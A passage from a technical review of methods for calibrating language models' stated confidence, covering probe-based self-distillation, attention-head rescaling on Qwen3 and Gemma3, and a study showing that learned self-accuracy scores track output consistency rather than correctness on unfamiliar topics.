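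| Trained on success rates | 9.3% | 87.8% | 22.7% | 74.7% |
| ConfTuner | 4.8% | 91.3% | 12.5% | 81.5% |
| Probe-SD | 2.4% | 92.8% | 11.3% | 78.3% |
| Probe-SD-Q | 1.2% | 93.0% | 9.9% | 78.5% |

Rescaling (second row) nearly eliminates the error on TriviaQA but leaves half of the original error on the other datasets. Nearly all of Probe-SD's gain comes from the edited numbers. When Xi and colleagues trained on the same responses without changing the numbers, ECE on the other datasets was still 52.2%.

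The probe's scores were also better targets than the model's measured success rates, even though the success rates were closer to the true accuracy on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues built two hybrids. The first kept the ranking of the success rates but rescaled them to have the same spread as the probe's scores. It gave an ECE of 23.3% on the other datasets, no better than plain success rates. The second kept the probe's ranking but used the values of the success rates. It gave 14.5%, which suggests that the ranking mattered most. Xi and colleagues think this is probably because the probe's ranking depends only on information in the hidden states, so the student model can learn a general rule for reproducing it. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden states do not show, and the student can only memorise that variation.

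However, ConfTuner has the highest AUROC on the other datasets even though it learns only from right and wrong answers, so the table does not show that a language model needs a hidden-state teacher. ConfTuner started from the finished model, while Probe-SD started from the base version. When Xi and colleagues also ran Probe-SD from the finished model, its ECE on the other datasets was 13.5% and its AUROC was 77.4%, both worse than ConfTuner's. ConfTuner's figures come from a single run, so the small difference in ECE may not mean much.

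Probe-SD does state confidence more consistently than ConfTuner, which trains only the final number. About 22% of responses state a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. The two confidences differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of these responses under ConfTuner and 0.1% under Probe-SD.

### Changing the components that produce the number

One can intervene while the model writes its confidence instead of retraining it. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems and then say whether it was confident, "yes" or "no". It answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

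After the model has written its answer, the intervention works as follows:

1. A probe reads the hidden state at layer 18, in the stretch of fixed text just before the "yes" or "no". It estimates the probability s that a confident answer would be wrong.
2. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the output of each attention head in layers 19 to 22 is multiplied by 1 + (g − 1)s, where g is a number learned for that head.

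For example, with g = 0.2 and s = 0.8, a head keeps 36% of its normal output. Li and colleagues trained only the 128 values of g. The loss pushes the model towards "no" when it was wrong and confident, penalises any large loss of confidence when it was right, and keeps most values of g near 1. The intervention cannot change the answer because the answer is already complete.

The table gives results on 5,000 new problems. Li and colleagues intervened at either the last token before the "yes" or "no" or the five tokens before that one.

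| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 66.5% | – | – |
| At the last token | 11.7% | 90.3% | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| At the five earlier tokens | 9.2% | 91.1% | 63.3% | 5.1% |

The last two columns cover only answers the model originally marked "yes". The version with the lower ECE is not necessarily more useful. Suppose 1,000 answers are marked "yes", and 780 of them are right. Intervening at the last token leaves about 696 right answers and 39 wrong ones marked "yes", while intervening at the earlier tokens leaves 740 and 81. If a user accepts only the answers still marked "yes" and ω is 4, V is 0.54 for the first version and 0.42 for the second. The second version is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is about equal to the benefit of a right one, or smaller.

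The method was weaker on Gemma3-4B, where intervening at the last token corrected 52.5% of the confident errors and changed 11.6% of the right answers. Intervening at the five earlier tokens corrected only 9.5% of the errors. Gemma's hidden states also differed less clearly between confident answers that were right and those that were wrong.

Li and colleagues compared their method with steering along a single direction, which had almost no effect. But they did not test the simplest alternative, writing "no" whenever the probe's estimate is above 0.5. That rule needs no changes to the attention heads, and comparing the two methods would show whether the intervention adds anything to the probe. The results show that the components behind the stated confidence can respond to evidence of an error, but they are limited to mathematics and a yes-or-no format.

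### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model can improve on all these measures without learning to recognise its errors in general. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from training to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and multiple-choice questions that the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

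This format lets a researcher calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether or not they are on the correct option. For M options with probabilities p_1, …, p_M, it is

consistency = 1 − (−Σ_j p_j log p_j) / log M

It is 0 when all options have equal probability and 1 when one option has all the probability. Here are four invented cases, each with four options, of which A is correct.

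| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the first three rows, consistency and accuracy rise and fall together. In the last row, the model reliably gives the same wrong answer, so its consistency is high but its accuracy is close to zero.

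The questions came from a broad science test (MMLU-Pro), a medical exam collection (MedMCQA) and a set of arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. Yax and colleagues made four-option and ten-option versions of the science and arithmetic sets, for a total of five datasets. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for instance, was tested on ophthalmology.

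They then added LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices beside the model's frozen weights, and a linear probe at the end of the network. They trained both so that the probe's output matched the original model's accuracy on each question. The model made this prediction before answering, as a probe score rather than a number in its text. The model can't answer questions with the adapters switched on, so the original version answers them.

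Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, though part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number. A score can also correlate with accuracy because it tracks consistency, so Yax and colleagues compared its correlations with both. For Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on medical questions, the score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

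The same pattern held across models. The correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the science and medical questions, but 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, while training had included easy additions and harder multiplications, which are very similar. Ophthalmology is further from surgery. Two further results support this explanation:

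- Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but switched to consistency on science and medicine.
- For each of 38,581 test questions, the researchers measured the average distance to the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the score was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Arithmetic probably supplies many of the nearest questions, so part of this correlation may reflect the difference between subjects.

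The models also learned the consistency signal early in training and the accuracy signal later. On science and medicine, the accuracy signal improved only on the training questions, as if the models were memorising which ones they had done badly on.

Yax and colleagues repeated all the training with the probe in the middle of the network, because a probe at the end might simply read consistency from the nearly finished answer. The score still tracked consistency, so consistency can be read well before the output, but the score lost most of its ability to track accuracy on arithmetic.

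### Why consistent errors stay hidden

When a model knows its subject, most of the answers it gives consistently are right, so consistency is a good guide to correctness. It fails when the model has learned something false, such as an error that many texts repeat. Yax and colleagues argue that a false belief can then produce the same internal signal as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model would distinguish them.

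Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions consistently, 700 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. On the other 200 its answers vary, and half of them are right. If the model answers everything, V = 0 at ω = 4, because the 200 wrong answers, each weighted by 4, cancel out the 800 right ones. Declining the 200 uncertain questions raises V to (700 − 4 × 100)/1,000 = 0.30. The 100 consistent errors still lower V by 0.40, and no threshold on consistency can remove them without also removing the 700 right answers. Better calibration does not help either, because a perfectly calibrated score based on consistency would be 87.5% for all 800 answers, including the 100 errors.

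Measurements on individual questions show the same weakness. In Yax and colleagues' medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's score greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. The score never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although accuracy on these questions was close to zero. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence was between 65% and 89%, depending on the source, and the probe's score was 67%. Asking the model repeatedly does not solve the problem because the samples can all repeat the same error, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also notes.

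The study by Yax and colleagues covers fairly small models, compressed to four bits per weight, and only one type of question. Models that write out their reasoning may find some errors that these models could not. Still, for factual errors, someone who wants warnings about consistent mistakes in a subject should probably train on labelled questions from that subject and check important answers against an outside source, even when confidence is high.

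### Constraining the language model's representations

The training methods in this section reward the model based on the confidence it states, train it to imitate a probe, or rescale its attention heads. Unlike TAC and spectral normalization, which constrain a classifier's internal representations, they leave the model free to arrange its hidden states in any way that produces the right output. One could constrain the hidden states during training in at least three ways, and the results above suggest what each could achieve.

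A contrastive loss would pull the hidden states of right answers together and push those of wrong answers away from them. Like a probe, it would need answers labelled right or wrong. If Yax and colleagues' finding carries over, the separation would be reliable for questions close to the labelled ones, but elsewhere it would mostly reflect consistency.

Spectral normalization could limit the LoRA adapters. An adapter adds a matrix BA to a frozen weight matrix W. If the largest singular value of BA is at most c, then for any two inputs x and x′ to that layer

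‖(W + BA)(x − x′)‖ ≥ ‖W(x − x′)‖ − c‖x − x′‖

With a small c, fine-tuning can't merge inputs that the original layer keeps well apart, but the adapter also can't separate inputs that W has already merged.

A distance-aware output layer, such as the Gaussian process layer in SNGP, could lower the model's confidence on unusual questions, but probably not on familiar-looking ones like the question about Einstein's first teacher. If a popular misconception appears thousands of times in the training data, the question and the false answer may both lie close to that data, so a score based on distance would not flag them.

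<!-- Editor's note: nobody searched for published work that constrains a generative model's representations during training, so this section does not say how much exists compared with classifiers. The last sub-section is reasoning from the results above. The accounts of ConfTuner, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt rest on later papers that tested them, and the account of Kalai et al. (2025) on papers that cite it. -->
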